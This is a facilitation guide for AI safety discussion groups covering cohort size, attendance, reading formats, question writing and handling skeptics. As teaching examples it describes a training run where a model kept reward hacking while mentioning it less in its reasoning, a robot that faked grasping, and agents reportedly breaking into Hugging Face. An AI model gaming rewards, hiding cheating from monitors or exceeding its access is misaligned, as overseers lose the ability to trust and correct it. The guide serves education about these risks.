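# Running AI Safety Discussion Groups: Questions, Exercises and Facilitation

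## Setting up the group: size, format and preparation

AI safety reading groups are small groups that meet weekly, usually for one or two months, to read and discuss texts about the risks of advanced AI. Student volunteers run many of them, and nonprofits run others, mostly online. Most follow a set syllabus with a new topic each week, such as how developers train language models on human feedback or how governments could regulate the companies that build the largest models. A facilitator guides the discussion rather than lecturing, because the content comes from the texts and participants use the meeting to work out what they think of it. A cohort is a fixed group of participants who go through a course together with the same facilitator.

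Many of today's groups descend from a discussion group in Cambridge, England. In 2020 it was the only regular AI safety activity in the city. Members read a paper or a blog post and met to talk about it, but nobody had settled whether members needed to know machine learning first. Newcomers got lost and stopped coming, while experienced members kept explaining the same basic ideas. Dewi Erwan was an organizer in the local effective altruism group, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Erwan discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, and Ngo offered to put together a curriculum.

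They tried out the course in early 2021 on two cohorts of five. All ten participants led their own AI safety groups, so the trial also trained future facilitators. For the summer round, Erwan expected about 50 applications and got more than 250. The course became known as AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Fundamentals, or AGISF. It took in 168 participants and 28 facilitators that summer. Cohorts met for seven weekly 90-minute discussions, with about two hours of reading before each.

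The team behind AGISF founded the nonprofit BlueDot Impact in 2022 and later renamed the course AI Safety Fundamentals. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, the organization has now trained more than 10,000 people, though the weekly format has changed less than the number of participants. In the course described in BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, participants spend two to three hours a week reading and writing, then join around eight peers for a two-hour discussion on Zoom.

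University groups run their own versions. Organizers from 13 of the roughly 70 such groups at the time pooled their opinions on what works, and most considered the BlueDot curricula a strong base for an introductory course. A new group can start from the same base, since BlueDot Impact lets anyone adapt its reading lists, exercises and discussion documents without asking, provided they credit the source and market the course under a name of their own. This permission does not cover the linked articles, many of which belong to other people, so a group that plans to print or translate them may need to ask the owners. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* shares session plans from the founders of the University of British Columbia group, for organizers who would rather follow a student group's example.

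### How many people

AGISF assigned four to six participants to each facilitator. BlueDot's cohorts are somewhat larger. *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) gives a working maximum of eight or nine for one BlueDot course, which used smaller groups in the final project phase to give each person more time with the facilitator. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* lists sections of about ten with two facilitators in the fall and spring, and about six with one facilitator in the online summer program. The Better Futures Fellowship, a remote course whose organizers have run 11 rounds of AI safety courses, takes four to eight participants.

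No program appears to have tested one size against another, so these numbers mostly reflect habit. Speaking time is a firmer basis for choosing. If eight people share a 15-minute discussion equally, each gets about 1 minute 52 seconds, assuming a silent facilitator and no pauses. Five people would get three minutes each, and ten would get a minute and a half. If people talk in pairs for ten minutes, each gets five minutes, however large the cohort, because all the pairs talk at once.

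Eight is a workable size if the group spends a good part of the meeting in pairs, for instance through think-pair-share, in which people write alone, talk in pairs, then discuss as a whole group. If eight people stay in one circle for two hours, some will say almost nothing. However, when BlueDot Impact interviewed people on its June 2024 alignment course, some found pair work less helpful for very technical ideas, where neither partner might know the right answer. A second facilitator helps with this, since a group of ten could split into two groups of five with a knowledgeable person in each.

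Organizers also need to consider how many people will still be attending in week six. In fall 2022 the Harvard and MIT groups enrolled about 130 people in 13 sections of about ten. Near the end of the semester, the *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reported that about 60 were still attending, fewer than five per section. Starting with ten left the sections at a sensible size. But sections of ten may also have driven some people away, and the attendance figures can't show whether they did.

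### Who goes with whom

The Cambridge discussion group had failed because it mixed beginners with experts, so AGISF's organizers designed their admissions to avoid that. They ranked applicants by prior knowledge of AI safety, machine learning expertise and career stage, then divided the ranking into blocks of 15. The applicants in each block and three facilitators at a similar level filled in an availability poll, and a scheduling program searched for three meeting times, one for each group of five. A student group with 20 applicants can do this by hand, and the important part is sorting by experience before looking for times.

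Facilitators on the 2021 round generally thought matching was important, and the participants' answers support this. About 83% of those who returned the final survey felt comfortable contributing to discussions. The rest gave reasons such as knowing less than their peers, being more junior than everyone else in the cohort, and language barriers. Matching is harder for a local group than for a worldwide online course because the pool is small. If a group has only enough people for one cohort, an introductory session on machine learning before the first discussion, which AGISF also offered, narrows the gap in knowledge a little.

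Putting friends in the same cohort may improve retention but make discussion less open. The Harvard and MIT organizers suspected that MIT lost more participants partly because fewer groups of friends had joined together. An organizer in Christchurch, New Zealand, observed that participants stayed within their social circles and were less willing to voice opinions they were unsure of. Letting friends join the same cohort but pairing them with other people seems a reasonable compromise.

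Availability polls cause more trouble than expected. In 2021 some people thought the poll's dates applied only to the first week, and on BlueDot's course some people offered single hours for a two-hour session. The form should ask for recurring weekly slots at least as long as the meeting.

### Attendance, and what to do when a cohort shrinks

All of the programs that have published figures lost people along the way.

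| Program | Where people read | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| AGISF, summer 2021 | At home | About 120 of 168 (71%) attended at least three quarters of the discussions |
| Harvard and MIT, fall 2022 | In the meeting | About 60 of 130 still attending near the end of the semester |
| AIS Collab Germany, winter 2023 | At home | About 90% at first, about 40% by week 8 |
| BlueDot Impact, March 2024 | At home | 71% at session 8 |
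| BlueDot Impact, June 2024 | At home | 67% at session 8 |
| AIS Collab Germany, summer 2024 | At home | About 78% at first, about 48% at the end |

Based on this table, a new organizer can reasonably expect to lose between a third and a half of the group. The figures shouldn't be used to rank the programs, because both the measures and the participants differ. BlueDot selects from a large pool of applicants, while the German program, a set of volunteer-led discussion groups, took nearly everyone who applied.

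Some people drop out before the first meeting. Of the 118 people who applied to AIS Collab Germany in winter 2023, 55 never came to a session. On BlueDot's March 2024 course, applicants had to confirm their place by submitting their availability, and Jones reports that 93% of those who confirmed attended the opening session. Selection surely explains part of the difference, but a confirmation step takes little effort to add. The organizers of the 13 university groups similarly recommended an application that takes at least 15 minutes, even for groups that plan to accept almost everyone. They also thought good food helped keep people coming.

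When a cohort shrinks, the usual remedy is to merge it with another. Under the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Attendance* rules, facilitators of its online discussion programs should contact staff when three or fewer people are actively attending. BlueDot Impact disbands very small cohorts and moves their members to other groups. Participants and facilitators on its June 2024 course said this was frustrating. In one case, staff gave a cohort little warning and no chance to carry on, which they later judged was probably a mistake. In BlueDot's interviews, some people who had changed cohorts felt welcome in their new group, but others felt less connected and became more hesitant to offer answers.

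It therefore makes sense to ask a small cohort what it wants before breaking it up. Three people have plenty of time to speak, at five minutes each in a 15-minute discussion. But they lack a range of views, and one more absence would leave only two people.

The evidence for strict attendance rules is weak. In March 2024 BlueDot began to remove anyone who missed two sessions in a row, and Jones found no obvious benefit. However, a software bug removed some people who should have stayed and may have kept some who should have been removed, so this wasn't a fair test of the rule. The Centre for Effective Altruism has a more lenient rule, which lets the facilitator decide whether to remove someone who has missed three sessions.

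### Reading at home

With take-home reading, participants read before the meeting and spend the whole meeting on discussion. The format works if people do the reading. Nearly everyone BlueDot interviewed said they had completed the required texts each week, often out of commitment to their cohort, but the interviews covered only people who had stayed to the end of the discussion phase, because those who had dropped out did not reply. Some interviewees read days ahead and took notes, some read just before the session, and some listened while exercising. Most asked an AI model to explain the difficult parts, and a few discovered only in the discussion that the explanation had been wrong.

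BlueDot Impact has published one facilitator's rules for getting participants to prepare. Two days before each session, the facilitator posts a reminder and asks anyone who can't prepare to reschedule. Before the call, participants write what they learned and what they still wonder about in the group's shared document, so it is clear early who hasn't written anything. The session opens with a few minutes of silent commenting on these notes. The facilitator then asks whether anyone hasn't prepared, and kindly asks them to move to another session and send a message about what got in the way. Under these rules, being prepared means having read the main texts and spent 15 to 30 minutes on the exercises, enough to explain one's own topic to a partner.

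The same facilitator used to let unprepared people stay as silent listeners, but they still disrupted the session and often came unprepared the next time too, so the facilitator switched to rescheduling. The facilitator explains the rules in the first session as defaults that the group can change. The facilitator also prepares, skimming the session plan (the timed list of activities for the meeting) before turning to the texts, and drafting answers to the exercises.

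All of this only works if there is another session to move to. BlueDot runs many cohorts in parallel, but in a student club with one meeting a week, anyone asked to reschedule misses that week's discussion. At a University of Buenos Aires group, most participants read the material but almost nobody did the exercises, so the organizers began to divide the room at the start of each meeting. Those who had completed the work went straight to open questions, and the others got a short summary first. This way nobody misses a week, but the group needs a second person to give the summary, and people may skip the work if they can count on a summary.

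### Reading in the meeting

The other option is to do the reading during the meeting. Everyone reads the first text in silence, the group discusses it, everyone reads the second, and so on. Harvard's group ran AGISF with take-home reading in spring 2022 and switched to in-session reading that fall, together with MIT. They lengthened the meetings from 90 minutes to two hours, shortened the readings so that most took 20 minutes or less, and spread the course over more weeks. MIT still assigns no work outside the weekly meetings. The organizers did not know whether in-session reading would suit online groups, but MIT's virtual summer program now seems to be trying it.

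The Harvard facilitators recommended printing the texts. Paper is easier to annotate and keeps laptops closed, so readers aren't tempted to open another tab. Printing also helps with the main practical difficulty: slower readers took about 1.5 times as long as faster ones. The facilitators usually waited for the last reader and left printed copies of optional texts on the table for those who had finished. If somebody is much slower than the rest, the group can start talking earlier and suggest that the person look at the next week's texts in advance.

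Waiting for slower readers takes a lot of time, however. In a two-hour meeting with three texts that a fast reader finishes in 15 minutes each, someone who needs 1.5 times as long will read for 22.5 minutes per text, or 67.5 minutes in total. That leaves 52.5 minutes for discussion, dinner and latecomers. The facilitator has to decide beforehand how long each discussion may last and which text to drop if a discussion runs over. It can be better to pause halfway through a long or difficult text and talk about it.

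Groups that read in session also cover less material. Eight two-hour meetings come to 16 hours, whereas BlueDot's technical course takes 30. The lighter load may be the format's whole appeal for students with a full timetable, but it may be too little for people considering a career change.

The Harvard and MIT organizers were convinced that the switch had worked. Participants seemed to understand the readings better, discussions went better with the text fresh in everyone's mind, and two hours of alternating reading and talk did not seem to tire people. Participants in the Harvard program rated it 8.6 out of 10, but about 40% of those who started had left, and only about 65% answered the final survey. If the 65% refers to the people who remained, the rating comes from roughly 39 of every 100 starters, presumably the happier ones. AGISF's participants, who read at home in summer 2021, rated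 their likelihood of recommending the course 8.5 out of 10. The two surveys asked different questions, and ratings this close can't show which format works better. Harvard's organizers also credited their facilitators, selective admissions and smooth logistics for the program's success.

Other organizers mostly agree with them. At a workshop for people who run AI safety groups, nine voted that reading should happen in the session and two voted against, though this was only a small poll of opinion. At the time, many university groups, perhaps most, still assigned reading at home.

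No one seems to have run a controlled comparison of the two formats in AI safety groups, though it would not be hard to do. The Harvard and MIT organizers sometimes gave different sections different texts to see which worked better. A university with several parallel sections could compare the formats the same way by assigning sections to them at random, keeping the texts and meeting length the same, and giving everyone, including those who leave, the same short test of understanding.

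## Writing discussion questions and exercises

A poor discussion question can waste a good text, whether people read it at home or in the meeting. *How to run a high-energy reading group* (Tessa Alexanian, 2021) describes a typical failure, based on experience with biosecurity groups. Six people sit around a table. Two have skimmed the text and two haven't opened it. Somebody asks "so, what surprised you about the paper?", somebody else leafs through their notes, and most people stay quiet.

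People can answer that question after reading only the title. Nobody can disagree with the answer either, because a person who says they were surprised presumably was. Each reply therefore ends the exchange, and the facilitator has to start again with the next person.

### What makes a question start a discussion

A question is more likely to start a discussion if it is specific, requires the reading to answer, and leaves room for people who have done the reading to reasonably disagree. Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, now archived, includes a good example. Participants consider the hypothesis that humans will eventually build AGI that transforms the world, name the most plausible ways it could be false, and estimate how likely those are. Their estimates will rarely match, so they have something to compare.

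Another prompt from the same week compares the arrival of AGI to the arrival of technologically advanced aliens and asks how persuasive people find the argument. Someone can answer "fairly" and stop there, so a facilitator could follow up by asking where the comparison is weakest.

Questions with one right answer are better for checking understanding than for starting discussion. In one of Ngo's exercises, participants explain why the AI agents in one reading are not examples of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns the wrong goal even though its developers rewarded the right behavior. This is good homework, but an open discussion of it ends once somebody gives the answer.

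Small changes in wording also seem to matter. *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, a review of BlueDot's course (Jones, 2024), concluded that asking how to improve a proposal was more productive than asking why it might fail or whether it would be useful. This was an impression rather than a measurement, but it makes sense, because people have to find a proposal's weakness before they can improve it, and the others can then argue about whether the fix would work.

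### From a vague question to a specific one

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a passage on reward hacking that is short enough to read in a meeting. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can check it for cheating. In one small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for hacking was accidentally applied to this reasoning.

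Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from about 11.2% at the start of training to about 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

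A facilitator could turn this into questions of very different quality:

- Weak question: "What do you think of Google's results?"
- Better question: "By the end, the model still mentioned about 64% of its hacks. Would you keep relying on its written reasoning to catch cheating?"
- Follow-up for those who would: "The silent share started at about one in nine and ended above one in three. At what share would you stop?"
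- Follow-up for everyone: "When the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed about the same. What does that rule out, and what would you measure next?"

Participants will probably answer the weak question with "it's worrying" and some nods. The better question lets one participant defend a monitor that still catches nearly two thirds of the cheating, and another reply that the hacks a model doesn't mention may be the ones that matter most.

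The facilitator should work through the numbers beforehand, because it is easy to mistake the 61% for a fall in the number of hacks the model admitted. If the signs of hacking track the true number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The model may just have written less about each hack. It is also best not to ask whether Gemini 4 Argon hides its cheating, since this run can't settle that.

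### Questions that participants write

Participants can write discussion questions too. In the 2021 round of AGISF, one facilitator had good results from giving participants about ten minutes at the start to read the suggested prompts, write their own and upvote the ones they liked. A commenter on Alexanian's post recommends a similar method, partly borrowed from reading groups at Stanford. People spend about five minutes adding questions to a shared document and writing "+1" next to the ones they want to discuss. A large group can then split into threes or fours, each with one of the popular questions.

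Voting shows the facilitator what people care about and lets those who dislike speaking up influence the agenda. But participants tend to write broad questions unless someone shows them an example. The same commenter found that very specific questions led to much more fruitful discussion, even when they were only parts of a larger question. If "Will AI be dangerous?" wins the vote, the facilitator can spend a minute asking the person who wrote it which step in the reading they doubt.

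When a group votes on which questions to discuss, it can also pass over a basic question that only one person needs answered. It helps to clear up simple confusions first and then vote on the remaining questions.

### Assigned roles

Alexanian also gives each participant a job to prepare, an idea adapted from the literature circles that some schools use:

| Role | Preparation |
|---|---|
| Discussion generator | One or two questions for the group |
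| Summarizer | A summary of three to five minutes |
| Highlighter | One or two passages worth discussing |
| Concept enricher | Some research on one or two confusing terms |
| Connector | One way to apply the reading in one's own life or work |

The meeting moves from role to role and keeps returning to the discussion generators. This format gives everyone a reason to read and something to say. Alexanian advises against it for groups of more than about six, or when the organizer can't predict who will come.

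Ninell, who ran an AGISF reading group in Berkeley in summer 2022, tried these roles in groups of four to six. The organizers assigned roles for only the first of the week's four or five readings, which was enough. They rotated the roles weekly because the summarizer and the discussion generator had more work. Ninell thought the roles got people to read and talk, but found the connector least useful, because people either made connections anyway or came up with artificial ones, and would have preferred more discussion generators.

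This is one organizer's account, and the Berkeley groups had agreed not to mention their professional backgrounds, which may also have livened up the discussions. Still, a new group could reasonably drop the connector and assign two discussion generators. The connector may suit Alexanian's other groups better, such as one at work that was reading about how to run events.

### One session, minute by minute

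BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* shows how to combine several activities in one meeting. BlueDot wrote it in March 2024 and replaced it that June, so it is most useful as an example of design. The course's second session, on arguments for and against worrying about advanced AI, took 110 minutes, with exercises beforehand.

| Time | Activity | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:15 | Open questions | Write alone (5 min), read and comment (2), discuss together (8) |
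| 0:15–0:50 | Contested statements | Vote (5), talk in pairs (10), discuss together (15), write a takeaway (3) |
| 0:50–0:55 | Break | |
| 0:55–1:35 | Misalignment cases | Hear the instructions (2), teach a partner (7), swap (7), explain to the group (21) |
| 1:35–1:50 | Wrap-up | Write takeaways and feedback (5), discuss together (5) |

The steps add up to 100 minutes, which leaves ten for moving between rooms and running over. People spend 24 minutes in pairs, so each gets about 12 of those minutes to speak.

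The opening questions help the facilitator find out what people didn't understand before the main activities build on it. Everyone writes first, so the most confident person doesn't set the topic. One suggested prompt is whether participants could explain the alignment problem (roughly, how to get AI systems to do what people want) to a friend, and what they would struggle with. The previous week's prompts included one about surprising developments in AI. Such a question is less of a problem here, because people have five minutes to write and the group discusses only the most interesting answers.

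The second activity is a think-pair-share built around a vote. Participants give their gut reaction to six statements, such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs" and "AIs will compete with humans for resources". The facilitator can add up to two of the group's own open questions. Voting commits everyone to a position before the discussion, and can reveal doubts that skeptics might otherwise keep to themselves. But the votes go into a shared table under people's names, so late voters can see what others chose. Having everyone decide on paper first would keep those earlier votes from influencing them.

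In pairs, people find statements they voted on differently and work out which beliefs explain the difference. For example, two people who disagree about whether good AIs will protect us may find that they agree about how many AIs will be well behaved, but that one of them expects attacks to be easier than defense. They can then discuss that narrower question with the whole group. The group discussion starts with one or two people summarizing their pair's conversation.

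The vote doesn't work if everyone agrees. Jones found too much agreement in the cohorts that tried the activity early. The course team tested other statements but still wanted more controversial ones. A specific policy can divide people better than a broad prediction. For example, "Developers should never penalize what a model writes in its reasoning" would probably split a group that had just read the Google passage.

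The third activity is peer teaching. Before the session, each participant researches a case in which an AI system did something its developers didn't intend. In one example, which BlueDot Impact links in the following week's plan, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

The teacher explains the case without notes, and the learner asks questions until they can explain from memory what the system was supposed to do, what it did, and which type of misalignment it shows. Outer misalignment means that developers rewarded the wrong thing. Inner misalignment means that they rewarded the right thing but the system learned a different goal. The robot case looks like outer misalignment, since the people judging the robot rewarded it for appearing to grasp.

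After the partners have swapped roles, the facilitator picks two to four learners to explain their partner's case to the whole group, and the partner who taught the case confirms or corrects each account. Learners have a reason to listen carefully because the facilitator may pick any of them. The correction keeps a misunderstanding between two people from spreading to everyone. A group that reads in session could hand out two one-page cases and pair people who have read different ones.

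Jones reports that participants consistently named peer teaching among their favorite activities. It went less well when somebody had researched their case carelessly, which also leaves their partner with one less case to learn from. A spare one-page case for anyone unprepared would help.

At the end of the vote, participants write down where they changed their minds or became more confident, and what they would still like to find out. They write takeaways again at the end of the meeting, when they also give feedback. Writing gives someone who has hardly spoken a way to contribute, and the facilitator can use the answers to choose next week's opening question.

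The first session of the same course had a 45-minute role-play. A fictional company is about to release an AI that can do many remote jobs, and the cohort has 24 hours' warning. People think alone for eight minutes, then spend twelve making a joint plan. The facilitator then reveals that North Korea has stolen the model and is using it to make threats. In responding, participants have to turn general worries into decisions about whom to call and what to ask for. Most participants found the role-play and the course's other new activities engaging, but some doubted that the scenario was realistic. BlueDot changed the story and gave facilitators more help with clarifying questions, so anyone who writes a scenario should prepare answers to the obvious questions.

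Landes's *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* links to the discussion documents and facilitator templates for BlueDot's current courses. One of these courses, described in BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, now covers the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The course also has parts on examining objections and on participants' own assessment of the situation, either of which could supply statements for a vote.

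### Why people skip exercises

AGISF's 2021 curriculum included exercises, mostly longer questions to think about during or after the reading. Many participants skipped them because facilitators never asked about them in the discussion. Respondents to the final survey rated the exercises 5.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.8 for the discussions and 7.5 for the readings. A minority found the exercises very helpful, so the questions may not have been the main problem.

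In the 2024 plans, participants used their homework in the meeting. Before the first session, they researched a complex software failure, then used it in the discussion to argue about what could go wrong if AI ran much of the economy. Before the third, they planned how to use human feedback to train an assistant to follow Wikipedia's style guide. In the meeting, they summarized their plans from memory and worked out with a partner what to do if they had no raters who knew the 50,000-word guide. They then improved their plans with constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles.

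Jones reports that participants felt accountable for doing the exercise because they would use it to teach their peers. Organizers can therefore test any exercise by asking when in the meeting somebody will need the answer. If nobody will, they should cut the exercise or label it optional, and expect few people to do it. Optional readings on the same course rarely had more than 20 readers, even though participants submitted more than 6,000 ratings of the required ones.

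If an exercise uses a real AI system, facilitators should also try it themselves in the week of the meeting. In the third session, participants chose a known chatbot weakness, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes, and tried to reproduce it in a live model. In March 2024 the course team could reproduce all but two of the listed problems in one version of ChatGPT, but today's models behave differently.

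### What education research adds

The rule against looking at notes is based on retrieval practice, which means recalling material from memory instead of rereading it. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 120 undergraduates read short passages and then either reread them or write down what they could remember, without feedback. Five minutes later, the rereaders recalled slightly more of the ideas (81% versus 75%). After a week, they recalled 42%, while those who had practiced recall remembered 56%.

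Discussion groups also usually meet a week apart, so the result fits reading groups fairly well. In BlueDot's peer teaching, though, learners recall a case only minutes after hearing it. A facilitator could have people practice recall after a longer gap by starting each meeting with two or three questions about last week's text, to be answered alone with notes closed. The experiment tested memory of short factual passages, so it doesn't show whether recall makes people better at judging an argument about AI risk.

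There is also good evidence that people can learn from each other when neither is an expert. In *Why Peer Discussion Improves Student Performance on In-Class Concept Questions* (2009), Smith, Wood, Adams and colleagues studied a university genetics course with about 350 students. Students answered a multiple-choice question alone, discussed it with their neighbors and answered it again. Before hearing the solution, they worked alone on a second question that tested the same idea in a different setting. Averaged over 16 pairs of questions, 52% of students were right at first, 68% after the discussion and 73% on the second question.

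Students did better on the new question than they should have if they had merely copied a neighbor's answer. Even among those who were wrong both before and after the discussion, 44% got the new question right. This is somewhat reassuring about pairs in which neither partner knows the answer, which came up as a complaint in BlueDot's interviews. However, the study had no comparison group that spent the same time thinking alone. In a follow-up two years later, *Combining Peer Discussion with Instructor Explanation Increases Student Learning from In-Class Concept Questions*, students did best when an instructor's explanation followed the discussion, so a facilitator who knows the answer shouldn't withhold it.

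An AI safety group could copy the method with misalignment cases. Each person classifies a case as outer or inner misalignment on their own, discusses it with a partner, classifies it again, and then classifies a new case on their own. The method won't work for the vote on contested statements, because those have no agreed answer and people's views may converge without getting closer to the truth.

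People are also poor judges of how much they have just learned. *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning in Response to Being Actively Engaged in the Classroom* (Deslauriers, McCarty, Miller et al., 2019) randomly assigned Harvard physics students to a polished lecture or to a class in which they first worked on problems in small groups. Both classes covered the same material, and the students swapped formats for a second topic. After the active classes, students scored nearly half a standard deviation higher on a test but rated their learning about half a standard deviation lower.

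The popularity of peer teaching therefore doesn't prove that it teaches the most, and an activity that people find tiring may still be worth keeping. But the physics students were taking a university course, whereas volunteers who feel they are learning nothing can stop coming, so it is worth explaining in the first meeting that recalling and arguing will feel harder than listening. The study also compared group problem-solving with a lecture. Most reading groups would otherwise have an unstructured conversation, so adding structure might help them less.

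## Leading the discussion and handling disagreement

Even with good questions, a discussion needs a facilitator to bring in quiet people, interrupt talkative ones and make sure people who disagree find out why. Most advice on how to do this comes from experience rather than research, and some of it conflicts.

### Before the discussion starts

Interrupting people is easier if they know in advance that it might happen. The facilitator whose preparation rules BlueDot Impact published also uses the first session to explain how turn-taking works and what happens when somebody talks for too long. In this facilitator's experience, people mind rules much less once they know the rules are meant to help them learn.

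*Running Program Sessions*, a facilitator guide for an introductory effective altruism course, suggests that participants who disagree try to work out what the other person thinks and why, instead of trying to convince everyone that they are right. This norm would suit AI safety groups too. The guide also asks people to explain their jargon and avoid dominating the conversation. It recommends at least 20 minutes of socializing in each of the first two sessions, since people are more comfortable speaking once they know each other. That is more than a fifth of a 90-minute meeting, but time before the start and during the break can count toward it.

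A small group can agree on norms in five minutes if the facilitator proposes a few and asks for objections. Harvard University's *Civil Discourse Handbook* has 20-, 30- and 45-minute lesson plans for setting norms, but these probably suit a semester-long class better than a reading group.

The answers that BlueDot's facilitator drafts beforehand also serve as a benchmark for responses, which are hard to challenge constructively without preparation. For open questions, a facilitator could prepare the best argument on each side instead. It is best to hold back the prepared answers and arguments until the group has tried the question, or people may wait for them.

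### The APPLES cycle

Facilitators can run much of a discussion by repeating six steps: ask, pause, pick, listen, elaborate and summarize, or APPLES for short. Saeri and Noetel, in *What we learned from training EA community members in facilitation skills*, adapted the cycle from *Mastering Facilitation* (2020). Suppose a group is discussing whether developers should penalize a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning. One round might go like this:

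- Ask: The facilitator says, "What could go wrong if developers penalize this?"
- Pause: Nobody speaks for about ten seconds, and the facilitator lets them think.
- Pick: "Ana, you wrote a note about this. What did you have in mind?"
- Listen: Ana says the model might keep cheating and stop writing about it. The facilitator lets her finish.
- Elaborate: "So the cheating would continue, but we'd lose the evidence. Would that also happen if they penalized the cheating itself?" Tom thinks it could, because the model might learn to cheat in ways that testers miss.
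- Summarize: "Ana worries about penalties on the reasoning, and Tom worries about any penalty. Is there one you would both accept?"

The summary ends with a new question, so the cycle can start again. Saeri and Noetel apply the steps loosely and suggest that facilitators keep asking themselves, "What is our purpose right now?" For example, the facilitator might pick somebody who understood the text to clear up a confusion, or somebody who looks doubtful to test an argument.

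Calling on people to speak can embarrass them. Facilitators can reduce this risk by choosing someone who has already written something on the topic and by letting anyone pass. They shouldn't respond to every comment, because participants will then talk to the facilitator instead of each other. Asking what the rest of the group thinks of a participant's point is often enough to get them talking to each other.

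### Common problems

| Problem | First response | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Wait, then let people write for two minutes | Split into pairs, or ask everyone in turn |
| One person dominates | Ask to hear from someone who hasn't spoken | Talk to the person privately afterward |
| Tangent | Ask how it relates to the question | Write it down and return to it at the end |
| Jargon | Ask the speaker to define the term | Keep a shared list of definitions |
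| Quick agreement | Ask why the group might be wrong | Have somebody argue the other side |

When someone has spoken for one to two minutes, BlueDot's facilitator raises a virtual hand as a signal to finish within two sentences or 30 seconds, whichever is shorter. If the speaker carries on, the facilitator steps in, briefly summarizes the point, which shows the speaker that somebody was listening, and passes to the next person. The limit is reasonable because two minutes is already slightly more than an equal share of a 15-minute discussion among eight people.

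When a question is met with silence, people may be thinking, or they may not have understood it. Giving them two minutes to write in a shared document helps in both cases. If the document stays empty, the facilitator can see that the question needs rewording.

Facilitators can easily miss that a group is agreeing too quickly, because the meeting feels pleasant. A vote on contested statements can reveal disagreement early, but sometimes the facilitator has to argue the other side. *Running Program Sessions* advises facilitators to make clear whether they are explaining a central idea of the course, reporting what some people believe, playing devil's advocate or giving their own opinion. Otherwise, participants may think an argument the facilitator made for the sake of discussion is the official view.

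### Where the advice conflicts

*Running Program Sessions* recommends raised hands for groups of more than four. BlueDot's facilitator also uses them by default, but lets people speak freely if the group moderates itself well, especially when the connection has little delay. Open conversation lets people reply while a point is still fresh. With a queue, the group has often moved on by the time the fourth person speaks. But open conversation favors people who are quick, confident and fluent in the language. For a new group of six to eight, raised hands seem safer, as long as the facilitator sometimes lets a direct reply or a quiet person jump the queue. BlueDot's facilitator keeps microphones on even with raised hands, so that people can react immediately, and mutes them only if there is echo or background noise.

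Facilitators also disagree about when to end a good discussion. BlueDot's facilitator changes the session timers when a conversation goes particularly well, and *Running Program Sessions* allows tangents as long as the discussion is making progress. Extending one discussion means cutting something else, which may be an entire text in a group that reads during the meeting. Participants who prepared that text at home may conclude that they don't need to prepare next time, much as people on the 2021 AGISF course skipped exercises that nobody discussed.

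When a discussion takes time away from the assigned text, the facilitator can consider whether next week's topic depends on that text. If it does, the facilitator should return to the text. If it doesn't, and most of the group is involved, the discussion is probably worth more than the text. If two people are arguing while six others watch, they can continue after the meeting.

### Responding to skeptics

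Skeptics make a group less likely to agree quickly, but a facilitator can easily treat them as a problem to solve. The facilitator should correct factual errors and explore real disagreements, so it helps to tell the two apart.

Many objections combine a claim about the facts with a judgment. *How my students think about AI* describes how students on a summer course reacted to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. None of them had heard of it, and their reaction was basically that OpenAI had told a model to hack something and it had done so. A facilitator can look up what OpenAI told the agents to do and correct the students if they have it wrong. After that correction, the group may still disagree about whether the incident is good evidence of how AI will behave in ordinary use, which is a matter of judgment.

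Some evidence suggests that correcting a factual error works better when the facilitator names the mistaken belief and explains why it is wrong, instead of only stating the correct fact. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) pooled 44 comparisons with 3,869 people and found that those who read texts written this way, called refutation texts, learned more than those in other conditions, by about 0.41 standard deviations. The studies tested written explanations of scientific topics, so a spoken correction in front of a group may work less well. If nobody is sure of the facts, the facilitator can note the question and look it up before the next meeting.

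For a real disagreement, the facilitator can take the group through four steps:

1. Restate the objection, and keep revising the restatement until the skeptic accepts it.
2. Break the argument into premises and find the one that people actually disagree about.
3. Ask each side what evidence would change its mind about that premise.
4. Have people argue the opposite view, then ask those who really hold it what was missing.

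The first step often takes longest, since people tend to restate a weaker objection that they already know how to answer. In the third step, both sides should say what would change their mind. If only the skeptic has to answer, the conversation becomes a test of the skeptic. Some people will say no evidence could change their mind, perhaps because they disagree about values, and the group can then discuss that instead.

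Johnson, Johnson and Smith (2000), in *Constructive Controversy*, report that people listen more openly when an opponent criticizes their idea but shows respect for their ability, and become more committed to their own ideas when the opponent implies that they are incompetent. Thanking a skeptic for an interesting point and moving on leaves the objection unanswered, though it may be polite.

### Structured academic controversy

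Arguing the opposite view is also part of a classroom method called structured academic controversy, or constructive controversy. Students work in groups of four, each split into two pairs. Each pair prepares the best case for its assigned position, presents it to the other pair and defends it in open argument. The pairs then swap sides and make the opposing case as convincingly as they can. Finally, all four stop advocating and write a joint position based on the best evidence from both sides.

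A reading group could do this in 40 minutes, with ten for preparation, three for each presentation, ten for open argument, three for each reversed presentation and eight for the conclusion. Because the facilitator assigns the positions, a lone skeptic doesn't have to face everyone else, and the others have to look for good arguments against their own view. The last step needs to change, because four people may not be able to agree on AI risk in eight minutes, and pressing them to agree could make the skeptic give in. They could instead write down what they still disagree about and what would help settle it.

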